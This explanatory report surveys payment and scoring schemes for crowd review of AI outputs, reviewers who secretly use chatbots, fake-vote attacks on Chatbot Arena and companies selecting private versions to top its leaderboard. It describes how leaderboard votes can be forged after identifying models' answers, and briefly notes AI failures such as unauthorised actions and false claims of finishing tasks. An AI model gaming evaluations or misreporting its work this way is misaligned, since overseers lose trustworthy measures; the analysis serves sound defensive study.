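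Under early peer-prediction rules, reviewers could generally earn more by coordinating their reports than by being honest. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example in which a plumber's clients receive $2.62 for a complaint that matches another client's report and $1.54 for matching praise. Honest clients would average about $1.41, so they could nearly double their pay by all agreeing to complain. Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each report with several others and paying most when it matches all but one. Unanimous groups then earn less than honest ones, since even a good plumber occasionally does a bad job. To calculate the payments, however, the organiser has to know how common good plumbers are and how often good and bad plumbers do good work.

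Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid most of this by estimating the deduction from the reviewers' own verdicts on other items. In a simple version of their rule:

1. Two reviewers judge a shared item, and each earns $1 if their verdicts match.
2. The organiser picks another item that the first reviewer judged and a different one that the second judged.
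3. Each loses $1 if their verdicts on those two unrelated items match.

If both reviewers pass everything, or both flag everything, the bonus and the deduction always cancel out and they earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when there are two possible verdicts, no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone makes full effort and reports honestly. The reviewers must not know which items produce bonuses and which produce deductions.

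The proof concerns average pay, which is small compared with the effect of luck when flaws are rare. Honest reviewers in the example earn an average of 4 cents per shared item when each bonus and deduction is $1. To raise that average to $1, the organiser would have to make each bonus and deduction $25. Even after 400 shared items, about one honest reviewer in 20 would have earned nothing or would owe money.

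Some of that bad luck comes from being paired with careless reviewers. In *REFORM*, Kanaparthy, Damle and Gujar (2021) suggest giving a reviewer a second partner if her verdict doesn't match the first partner's and her reputation is higher than his. If any partner has a 50% chance of matching her, and she outranks the first one 80% of the time, this raises her probability of a match from 50% to 70%. They tested the idea only in simulations. Their reputation score also comes from matching other people's reports, so a reviewer who often disagrees for good reason would get few second chances.

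A greater weakness for safety review is that the rule rewards an honest flag only if colleagues are likely to recognise the same kind of flaw. Suppose a pharmacist notices a dangerous dose that none of her colleagues on the panel would recognise. They flag the reply only at their false-alarm rate of 5%, which is below the base rate of 8.25%, so she loses about 3 cents if she flags it and earns about 3 cents if she stays silent.

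Reviewers can also coordinate on something other than quality. If they all flag every reply longer than the median, their verdicts match on every shared item but on only half of the unrelated pairs. They earn 50 cents per item, more than 12 times as much as honest reviewers, for a check that takes a second. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that reviewers have no other shared cue.

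### Rating scales and correlated agreement

Many review guides ask for a rating rather than a yes or no, and exact matching works badly for ratings. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes two people grading essays from 1 to 5. If one thinks an essay deserves a 1, the other is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2, so the organiser can't tell 1s from 2s.

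Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem was in 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other. Exact matching is safe if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely than usual. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

Their alternative, correlated agreement, first asks which pairs of ratings occur together more often than chance would produce. For ratings $i$ and $j$, the difference is

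$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j),$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that two reviewers give those ratings to the same item. The organiser treats any pair with a positive $\Delta_{ij}$ as a match, then calculates the bonus and deduction as before. A 1 and a 2 from the two essay graders would count as a match, so they gain nothing by merging the grades. With only two verdicts, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. In the chatbot example, $\Delta$ is about 0.02 for two flags and 0.02 for two passes, which together give the average pay of 4 cents.

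No set of strategies pays more than honesty under this rule, and anyone who reports without looking earns zero on average. The rule doesn't always reward fine distinctions, though. If severity ratings of 2 and 3 match exactly the same ratings from colleagues, a reviewer earns the same for reporting either one.

The rule needs only two reviewers and three items, but the organiser must know which ratings tend to occur together or estimate this from many reports. It also assumes that the items look alike before anyone reads them. Mixing recipes with questions about overdoses breaks this assumption, because reviewers can guess from the topic which replies their colleagues will flag.

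### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different solution in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks each reviewer for her own verdict and for the share of other reviewers who will give each verdict. It rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted, and it separately rewards accurate predictions. The score for verdict $k$ is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of reviewers who gave verdict } k}{\text{average predicted share for verdict } k},$$

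where the average is a geometric mean.

The method works because people who notice a flaw expect more flags than people who don't. In the chatbot example, a reviewer who sees a flaw predicts that 33% of the others will flag the reply, and one who sees none predicts 6%. If the reply is flawed and the crowd is large, 70% flag it, but the average prediction is about 20%. Each flag then scores 1.27 and each pass −0.91. If the reply is sound, a flag scores −0.28 and a pass 0.03. A reviewer who sees a flaw can't be sure the reply is flawed, but her average score is 0.38 if she flags it and −0.37 if she passes it.

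Unlike the original peer-prediction method, this one does not require the organiser to know how common flaws are. But the reviewers must all start with the same beliefs about how common they are, and enough reviewers must judge each item to give a stable percentage, which takes far more than three votes per reply. A later version works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that reviewers earn its maximum reward if they all give the same answer.

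The original version has a weaker form of the same problem. If the organiser weights the verdict and prediction scores equally, the reviewers' scores always add up to zero. Reviewers who all pass every reply without reading it, and predict that everyone else will pass it too, therefore earn the same on average as honest reviewers.

### Experiments with real people

Even when honesty is an equilibrium in theory, people may not choose it. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with almost 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Small groups played a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween. Each player in a group privately received an M&M or a gummy bear from the same house, then reported which one it was. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type of house and 70% at the other, so a player's own sweet gave a clue about what the others had received.

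In the first version, two matching reports of M&M's paid $1.50, while honest reporting would have paid an average of $0.91. The share of three-player groups in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% over 20 rounds. Only about 5% of the groups ended with everyone reporting honestly.

The researchers then tried payments for groups of four that made it unprofitable for all four to give the same report. In one version, each player earned $0.15 per round if all four reports matched, compared with an average of $0.50 if all four players were honest. Players mostly stopped coordinating, but no group settled on honest reporting. When other workers played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds reported honestly throughout.

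Flat pay would probably do worse in a real review. The players learned which sweet they had without any effort, but a reviewer may have to spend 15 minutes checking a reply. The players also played repeatedly with the same people and could see a summary of the others' earlier reports, which a review platform can prevent. Gao and colleagues tested an older rule that lacked Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction for matches on unrelated items.

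In another experiment, which Lehmann reviews, getting information did take effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Participants could draw a marble from the true box as a clue, but only after doing an extra unpaid task. People whose pay depended on other participants' answers did this task more often than people on flat pay, but less often than people whose pay depended on the right answer. The researchers explained the payments in full, so this is fairly good evidence that peer-based pay can motivate people to look for information.

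Tests of Bayesian truth serum are harder to interpret, because researchers usually tell participants, without explaining the formula, that honesty will earn them the most. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, including some that the researchers had made up. People who received this assurance claimed to recognise fewer invented names, even when they also earned money for each name they claimed to know. The assurance may have worked just as well without any formula. In one experiment, people saw only their scores, with no assurance, and still claimed fewer invented names as they went on, which weakly supports the formula itself.

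Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend peer-based pay schemes for practical use. Two studies, one of student grading and one of online workers, did find that a related method slightly improved data quality. None of these experiments tested whether peer-based pay helps reviewers find rare flaws in AI outputs.

### Sapien's deposits and hidden votes

Sapien, a company that supplies data labelling and review, has proposed making reviewers risk their own money. Its chief executive describes the system in Stone (2026), in *Proof of Quality*. Sapien calls the people who do a task contributors and those who review it validators. Together with the company's web page, Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality*, his article gives the following sequence:

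1. The client defines good work and sets the number of validators and the skills they need.
2. Contributors and validators deposit SAPIEN, the company's cryptocurrency. This deposit is known as a stake.
3. Each validator reviews the work alone and submits a hidden commitment to a verdict.
4. Once all the commitments are in, the validators reveal their verdicts, and software checks that nobody has changed one.
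5. The system combines the verdicts, giving more weight to validators with larger stakes.
6. Validators who agree with the result earn a reward, and the others lose some of their stake, a penalty known as slashing. A public blockchain stores a record of the review.

The commitment is a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the verdict. Anyone can check that a revealed verdict produces the same hash, but working backwards from the hash is impractical. With only two possible verdicts, however, a colleague could compute both hashes and see which one matches, so these schemes usually hash the verdict together with a long random number that stays secret until the reveal.

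Hiding votes stops validators from copying each other on the platform, which they could do with PeerBench's visible reviews. But they can still talk elsewhere, make the same mistake, or all pass a reply because they expect everyone else to pass it, so their agreement is not necessarily the "genuine independent judgment" that Stone claims it is.

Stone's main argument for stakes is that reputation systems are "free to build and cheap to burn". He says Sapien tried them during more than two years of work on 195 million tasks. A dishonest reviewer could spend weeks earning a high score, use it to cheat on one valuable task and disappear. This weakness is real, but he overstates it, because building the record that many requesters wanted on Mechanical Turk took almost 200 hours, and a reviewer who loses a good record also loses the work it would have brought.

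Sapien has since moved away from requiring stakes on every project. In May 2026, it announced in its newsletter that clients could choose how much assurance they wanted, and that it would use stakes only on projects where they "add value". Clients can also use their own vetted reviewers. The company said it was focusing on skilled review in fields such as security and medical imaging, and that its basic weekly tasks would not return in their old form. It said it aimed to launch the first full version in the third quarter of 2026.

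The change makes sense if skilled reviewers already have something to lose. A radiologist who reviews scans under her own name risks her professional standing, so a stake gives her less extra reason to be careful and may discourage her from taking part. All of this is a vendor's account of its own product. The May announcement reported that the first clients had completed their trials, but neither it nor Stone's article compares the error rates of reviewers with and without stakes.

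### When a stake deters cheating

Suppose a reviewer can gain $g$ by cheating, perhaps because someone has offered her a bribe to pass a bad dataset. The organiser detects the cheating with probability $p$. If caught, she loses her stake $S$ and the future earnings $F$ that she expected from the platform, but keeps the bribe. Cheating pays if

$$g > p\,(S+F).$$

A reviewer who has a 30% chance of being caught, and would then lose $300 in future earnings, profits on average from any bribe above $90. If the reviewer would also lose a $200 stake, the bribe has to exceed $150.

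| Future earnings | Stake | Limit at 10% detection | Limit at 30% detection | Limit at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | None | $30 | $90 | $150 |
| $300 | $200 | $50 | $150 | $250 |
| None | $200 | $20 | $60 | $100 |

For the reviewer with $300 of future earnings, the $200 stake has the same deterrent effect as raising detection from 30% to 50%. A stake is most useful against a reviewer who is about to leave, since she has no future earnings to lose. But at 30% detection, a $200 stake deters her only from taking bribes of up to $60. Deterring the cheat in Stone's example, who waits for one valuable task, would require a much larger stake.

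The condition also assumes that the organiser punishes only cheats. If honest reviewers lose their stakes and future work with probability $h$, the limit falls to $(p-h)(S+F)$. When the organiser treats disagreement with the consensus as proof of bad work, $h$ can be larger than $p$.

Suppose five validators with equal stakes judge the chatbot replies from the earlier example, and the system slashes anyone who votes against the majority. A validator who notices a flaw has a 40% chance of matching the majority if she flags the reply and a 72% chance if she passes it. Over all replies, an honest validator votes against the majority 6.0% of the time, while one who passes everything unread does so 3.3% of the time. With a $50 penalty, the honest validator loses an average of $3.00 per reply and the lazy one loses $1.65, and a larger penalty widens this gap.

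An organiser could soften this by slashing people only for repeated errors. For example, Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, an undated and apparently earlier document, prescribes a warning or retraining for occasional low-quality work, the loss of up to 25% of the stake for repeated problems or false validations, and up to 100% for fraud. But an honest validator who keeps noticing flaws that others miss would still build up a record of apparent errors.

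### How stakes favour wealth and punish correct minorities

Slashing does additional harm when votes are weighted by stake. Suppose one validator recognises a slur that the other four don't know, and she loses 25% of her remaining stake each time she flags it. After three flags, she has 42% of her original stake left, so her fourth flag carries less than half the weight of her first. The agreement-based weights discussed earlier would also have reduced her influence, but without taking her money.

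Stone argues that confident reviewers will stake more, so a large stake is a sign of a reliable verdict. This may work when comparing one reviewer's verdicts, since she can stake more on those she is sure of. Between reviewers, the size of a stake also depends on how much money each person has. Stone mentions data labellers in Nairobi who said they earned less than $2 an hour. A $200 stake would equal more than 100 hours' pay for one of them, but four hours' pay for a Project Lily reviewer on $50 an hour.

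In the older Sapien document, people with larger stakes also earn higher pay. Someone who locks up 2,500 tokens for a year earns 1.5 times the normal reward, the same multiplier as the top 20% of performers. Someone who stakes 250 tokens for 30 days earns 1.004 times the normal reward.

Stone acknowledges that large holders could dominate the consensus and lists several possible remedies. The system could cap each validator's share of the total stake, although this would also limit how much a confident expert could earn. It could give each additional token less influence, for example by using the square root of the stake. Someone who stakes 100 times as much would then have ten times the weight, unless she split her stake between many accounts. The system could also draw validators by lottery, with better odds for those with good reputations, but this would bring back the reputation scores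 that Stone criticises. The last option, choosing the validators with the largest stakes, would make wealth even more important.

### Paying for flags that an expert confirms

An organiser can avoid several of these problems by occasionally checking reports against the truth. Lehmann notes that if every report has some chance of a proper check, the organiser can make honesty the best strategy whatever the other reviewers do. Peer-based payments cannot guarantee this.

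In the chatbot example, the organiser could send every flagged reply to an expert, pay a $40 bonus for each confirmed flaw and deduct $5 for each false alarm. An honest reviewer would earn an average of $1.16 per reply on top of her basic pay. Someone who passed everything would earn no bonus, and someone who flagged everything would lose an average of $2.75 per reply. The expert would check about 83 of every 1,000 replies for each reviewer, or fewer when several reviewers flagged the same ones. The organiser could also check one flag in five, chosen at random, and make the bonus and deduction five times as large, but the reviewer's income would then depend more on luck.

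Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks too wasteful to provide the right incentives on their own, but they show that a few trusted reviewers can strengthen a peer-based scheme. Under their rule, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is even a small chance that someone trustworthy and better than random will judge each item. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes starting with a few gold questions, identifying the workers who answer them correctly, and using items on which several of them agree as further tests. As with other gold questions taken from the crowd, any errors these workers share would be treated as correct answers.

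Expert checks would also help the pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose that her colleagues miss. If she is 90% sure of the mistake, flagging it earns her an average of $35.50, however the others vote. But the expert who checks her flag must know enough about drug doses to see that she is right.

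## How reviewers and outsiders game the system

A reviewer who games a review system usually wants to finish sooner or get a better score than her work deserves. An outsider, such as a company whose model appears in a public ranking, may want a particular verdict. The motive determines which defence will work. A gold question can expose a reviewer who clicks at random, but it won't stop a company from testing 27 versions of its model and publishing the best one.

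### Reviewers who let an AI do the work

Clicking at random saves the most effort, but gold questions can detect it. A reviewer can now paste each item into a chatbot instead and get a plausible verdict with written reasons. If the chatbot does well on the gold questions, a good score on them no longer shows that the reviewer has read anything.

In 2023, Veselovsky and other researchers in Switzerland had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the estimate may not apply to hired experts who rate replies.

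But some of those experts do use AI. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for it. One told him that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". This is one person's impression, and it leaves out everyone the auditors missed.

An internal document bars these auditors, who are also contractors, from using GPTZero or any other AI detector because detectors are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect her, since that would help others hide their AI use.

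Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they leave innocent contractors with little defence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and auditors recognise 70 of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the other 900. Of the 115 suspects, 45 are innocent, and none of those 45 knows which writing habit they have to explain. Mercor says it removes people only after confirming that they used AI, but auditors can confirm very little from dashes and stock phrases alone.

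These signs also appear mainly in written work. An auditor who sees only numerical scores has no writing style to examine, so they have to look for fast work or unusual patterns across many items.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox of either choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this mattered, because hundreds of others were rating too. International Business Times Australia quotes the contractor as adding that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

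The contractor's doubt is reasonable if many people rate each item. If honest reviewers prefer the better of two replies 75% of the time, and one reviewer in 20 always votes against their honest preference, the better reply still gets 72.5% of the votes. But if only one person rates each pair, every sabotaged rating goes into the data with no other ratings to offset it. Gold questions should expose this contractor fairly quickly, unless the contractor can recognise them.

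### Why copied answers look like a reliable consensus

Several reviewers who consult the same chatbot can make a crowd look better while making it less accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are flawed. Each honest reviewer catches 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound replies, while the chatbot catches 40% and wrongly flags 2%. Five honest reviewers who make mistakes independently and decide by majority vote would catch about 84 flaws. If three of the five copy the chatbot, its verdict always has the majority, and the panel catches 40.

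The three copiers agree with each other on every reply, while the two honest reviewers agree with the majority on only 88.5%. A reputation score based on agreement would therefore rank the copiers highest, and so would the Dawid-Skene model. Even measuring overall accuracy would hardly help the organiser identify the copiers, since the chatbot they copy is right on 92.2% of replies and an honest reviewer on 92.5%.

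Payment rules meant to reward honest reviewing can fail in the same way. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with a bonus and deduction of $1 each, two honest reviewers here would each average 7.6 cents per shared reply, while two copiers would average 10.9 cents.

### Scoring reviewers against the model they may have copied

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to score reviewers that does not reward this kind of agreement. The organiser asks a language model to label the items too, then compares reviewers only on items that received the same label from the model. For each label $k$, she calculates

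$$\Delta_{ij\mid k} = P(i,j\mid k) - P(i\mid k)\,P(j\mid k),$$

where $P(i,j\mid k)$ is the probability that two reviewers give an item the verdicts $i$ and $j$ when the model has labelled it $k$. The rest works as in correlated agreement, except that the model must also have given the same label to the two unrelated items used for the deduction.

If two reviewers copy the model, they pass every reply that it passed. They match on shared replies but just as often on unrelated ones, so the bonus and deduction cancel. Honest reviewers still earn something, because among the replies that the model passed, they tend to flag the same ones. In the example, the average payments per shared reply are:

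| Pair of reviewers | Ordinary rule | Comparison within the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest reviewers | 7.6 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Two copiers | 10.9 cents | 0 |
| One honest reviewer and one copier | 4.4 cents | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human judgments. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the crowd copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer.

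The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
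| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The new method was much better on the chatbot comparisons but only 0.01 to 0.02 better than the best alternative on the comments. It was also steadier across the simulated crowds. In the least favourable tenth, its AUC for the chatbot comparisons was 0.77 or lower, while the other methods scored 0.45 or lower and so tended to rank cheaters above real workers. The Dawid-Skene model often did better when all the cheaters were guessing or repeating the common answer.

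Having the model's labels for half the items was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, but the organiser has to guess which model the cheaters use. When she used a different model, the cheaters' answers were often still clearly related to honest workers' answers, so copying could earn a positive score.

The test also treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated, and none of its cheaters mixed their own judgment with the model's. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work rather than dismiss them. An honest reviewer who always agrees with the model also scores zero, so the method suits questions on which people know something the model doesn't. On other questions, the organiser could save money by asking the model directly.

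### Fake accounts, collusion and abandoned records

A reviewer can gain more influence than her record justifies by voting from many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. She can also collude with other reviewers, agreeing to support each other's verdicts or raise each other's scores. Both tactics defeat the consensus rule, which counts the votes as separate opinions.

Random assignment is a good defence against small groups. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts and assigns three at random to each item:

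| Accounts under one group's control | Panels on which the group has a majority |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.8% |
| 300 | 21.6% |

Volunteer systems are more exposed to coordinated voting because reviewers choose their own items, so even ten accounts can vote on the same item and outvote two or three honest reviewers. Once a group is large enough to regularly decide verdicts, its members also build up excellent records of agreement, as the coordinated raters did in the simulations of Community Notes.

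*WorkerRep* (Bhatia and Dubey, 2020) describes a crowdwork platform that would run on the Ethereum blockchain and assign reviewers partly at random. Workers would have to commit to their finished work before learning who would review it, so they could not adapt it to a friend's tastes. This would make collusion harder, but the platform could not stop a reviewer from sharing the work with someone else.

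Bhatia and Dubey also discuss what they call a re-entry attack, in which someone abandons an account with a bad reputation and opens a new one. Its success depends on how much the organiser trusts newcomers. Suppose everyone starts with seven imaginary correct answers and three imaginary mistakes, as in the earlier voting example. A reviewer who then gets 10 of 20 gold questions right has a weight of ln(17/13), or 0.27. A new account has a weight of ln(7/3), or 0.85, so the reviewer can triple their influence by starting again. Giving new accounts almost no weight would remove this advantage, but honest newcomers would then have little influence too.

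WorkerRep tries to discourage people from opening many accounts by charging a deposit at registration and returning an amount that depends on the person's reputation when she leaves. A $20 deposit would raise the price of 100 accounts to $2,000. That might deter a contractor who wants a few extra tasks, but probably not a company with a product launch at stake. Honest newcomers would also have to pay $20 before they had earned anything.

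Identity checks can replace the deposit, but Bhatia and Dubey reject them because they require a central authority. The checks also shut out honest people who lack an accepted document, and may put off those with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who reviews her own company's model. Most other newcomers give up a few minutes and some privacy. The checks make it harder to create fake accounts or start over under a new name, but verified reviewers can still collude or lend someone their accounts.

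### Fake votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a vote can be worth a lot to someone other than the voter. AI companies advertise their positions on its leaderboard, and anyone can vote. The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

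$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, while a lead of 10 points means only 51.4%.

Voters don't learn which models wrote the two answers until they have voted, which is supposed to stop them from favouring one company. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, found that this protection was weak because software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

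The researchers then used an offline copy of the leaderboard, built from about 1.7 million real votes, to estimate how many dishonest votes would change a model's rank. They did not manipulate the live site. Some of their results were:

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

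The site chooses the models and the attacker's target rarely comes up, so an attacker needs far more conversations than votes. The extra conversations give the site a better chance of noticing the attack. The study estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The researchers told its operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on further defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

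Another defence would reject or give less weight to votes on previously used questions. The study estimates that an attacker would then pay about $2.20 for each new question. Moving a model from second to first would cost about $1,500 if only the 696 votes needed new questions, or $99,000 if all 45,000 conversations did.

Some defences would also affect honest voters. Logging in takes little effort, since most already have an email account, but according to the study, people may use the site differently if they are no longer anonymous. The study also tested slightly altering the published scores, so that attackers who used them to imitate typical votes could be detected. Larger alterations caught more attackers but put more models in the wrong order. No defence can fully stop an attacker with enough money to hire real people, but according to the study, the defences make an attack much more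 expensive.

It takes fewer votes to change a ranking when the models' scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the leader had lost to a much weaker model.

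Removing two votes changed the winner, which shows that the two models were almost tied and their order meant very little. An attacker couldn't necessarily change the winner with two votes, because attackers can't delete other people's votes. MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully written questions and expert reviewers, was more robust. Changing its winner required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%.

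### How companies gain by choosing which models to submit

A company can also improve its ranking without any dishonest votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and ten by Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

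Every measured score includes some luck, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. If 27 versions are equally good and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level. With ten versions, it will be about 15 points above.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

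The paper also simulated the effect, but its two estimates are hard to reconcile. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but only about 50 from testing 20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first estimate requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Luck in the voting alone is unlikely to produce differences that large, so the versions themselves would have to differ. Part of the gain would then be real, because the company would have found a version that Arena's voters prefer.

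According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged that it had submitted a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard. When it later submitted the ordinary version, it did significantly worse. Voters may prefer the optimised version for reasons that matter little outside the leaderboard.

Companies can also learn voters' tastes from the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on questions from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

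Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of their own models. Arena disputed parts of the paper. It said it shows the best models more often, whichever company makes them, to improve users' experience. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, because a company can still use the private scores to decide which model to release.

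Arena could remove the advantage from luck by discarding the votes from private testing and scoring the released model on new ones, but companies would still benefit from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues want the site to limit each company to testing about three versions at a time and to publish every version's score. Publishing the scores would show readers whether a high score came from one attempt or 27.

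LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025 under the site's previous name, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. The site also began a public log of changes to its methods that month. Both steps make the ranking easier to audit, but neither shows how many private versions a company tried.

### Arena in 2026

Arena began as a university research project and is now a large business. In January, LMArena (2026) announced it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and had more than five million monthly users. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that its annual revenue, projected from current sales, reached $100 million in June. Arena has also added an alignment category, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

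Arena earns much of its revenue by selling evaluations to AI companies, and it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. This gives Arena a financial reason to avoid rules that its customers dislike, such as a strict limit on private testing, but it does not show that Arena favours them.

The site's size protects its newest models from manipulation less than it seems to, because their scores can rest on far fewer votes than those of older models. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings for 12 to 18 October, lists the number of votes behind each score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall board with 1525 points from 4,892 votes, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507 points from 6,272. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1498 points from 84,095 votes.

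Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each win 55% of their comparisons against opponents of similar strength. By a rough calculation, without any defences, Claude Opus 5.5 would need about 380 false wins to draw level with the leader, and Claude Opus 4.6 would need about 7,800. A new model is therefore easiest to promote just after its launch, when its rank gets the most attention.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) predicts that manipulation is feasible on Arena's smaller boards, such as those for code and search, which have roughly 100,000 votes each. It predicts that an attacker would need more dishonest votes on the main text board, which has more than five million votes. The defences it suggests include blocking bots and grouping similar questions. Grouping could prevent a flood of one type of question from dominating the ranking.

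Arena could also tell readers how secure each lead is. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many dishonest votes a ranking claim can withstand, and tests the method on 1.8 million Arena votes. If one model leads another by 1,000 votes in their direct comparisons, the lead survives 999 forged votes but only 499 flipped ones, because each flipped vote takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the other model. Publishing this number would help readers judge the risk of fake votes, but it would not reveal that a company had tested 27 versions, since every vote in those tests could be honest.

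## Whether crowd review catches safety failures

Honest, skilled reviewers can still miss dangerous failures, for reasons that depend on the kind of failure. They can easily recognise instructions for making a poison, but the sample they review may not include any. A wrong answer backed by an invented quotation can convince everyone who reads it. Reviewers can detect a chatbot's growing tendency to flatter people only by comparing many conversations, and an AI agent can break into a system through thousands of steps that each look harmless.

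### Harm visible in a single answer

Reviewers are most likely to catch a safety failure when a single answer contains all the evidence, but even then a majority vote is unreliable. In the DICES study, the crowd's majority passed many conversations in which in-house experts saw a safety problem. Sending answers to an expert after fewer flags can help, but only if a reviewer sees the dangerous answer.

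Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and reviewers read a random sample of 2,000. The probability that the sample contains no dangerous answer is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the reviewers have about an 18% chance of seeing one.

A clean review is therefore weak evidence of safety. If a share $r$ of all answers is dangerous and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the dangerous ones they read, the probability that they find nothing in $n$ answers is

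$$(1-cr)^n.$$

A clean review rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate $r$ that would make this probability lower than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{3}{cn}.$$

| Catch rate | Highest rate that a clean review of 2,000 leaves possible | Clean answers needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15% | 30,000 |
| 70% | 0.21% | 43,000 |
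| 30% | 0.50% | 100,000 |

If reviewers who catch 70% of dangerous answers find none in their review, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day could still give up to 2,100 dangerous ones a day. Reading 30,000 answers at 15 minutes each would cost $300,000 if reviewers earned $40 an hour. A large developer could afford that before a major launch, but probably not for every minor update.

The catch rate in the formula is specific to each kind of flaw. If no reviewer on the project knows that two drugs are dangerous together, the catch rate for outputs that miss this danger is close to zero, and even a large review that finds no such outputs puts no useful limit on how often they occur.

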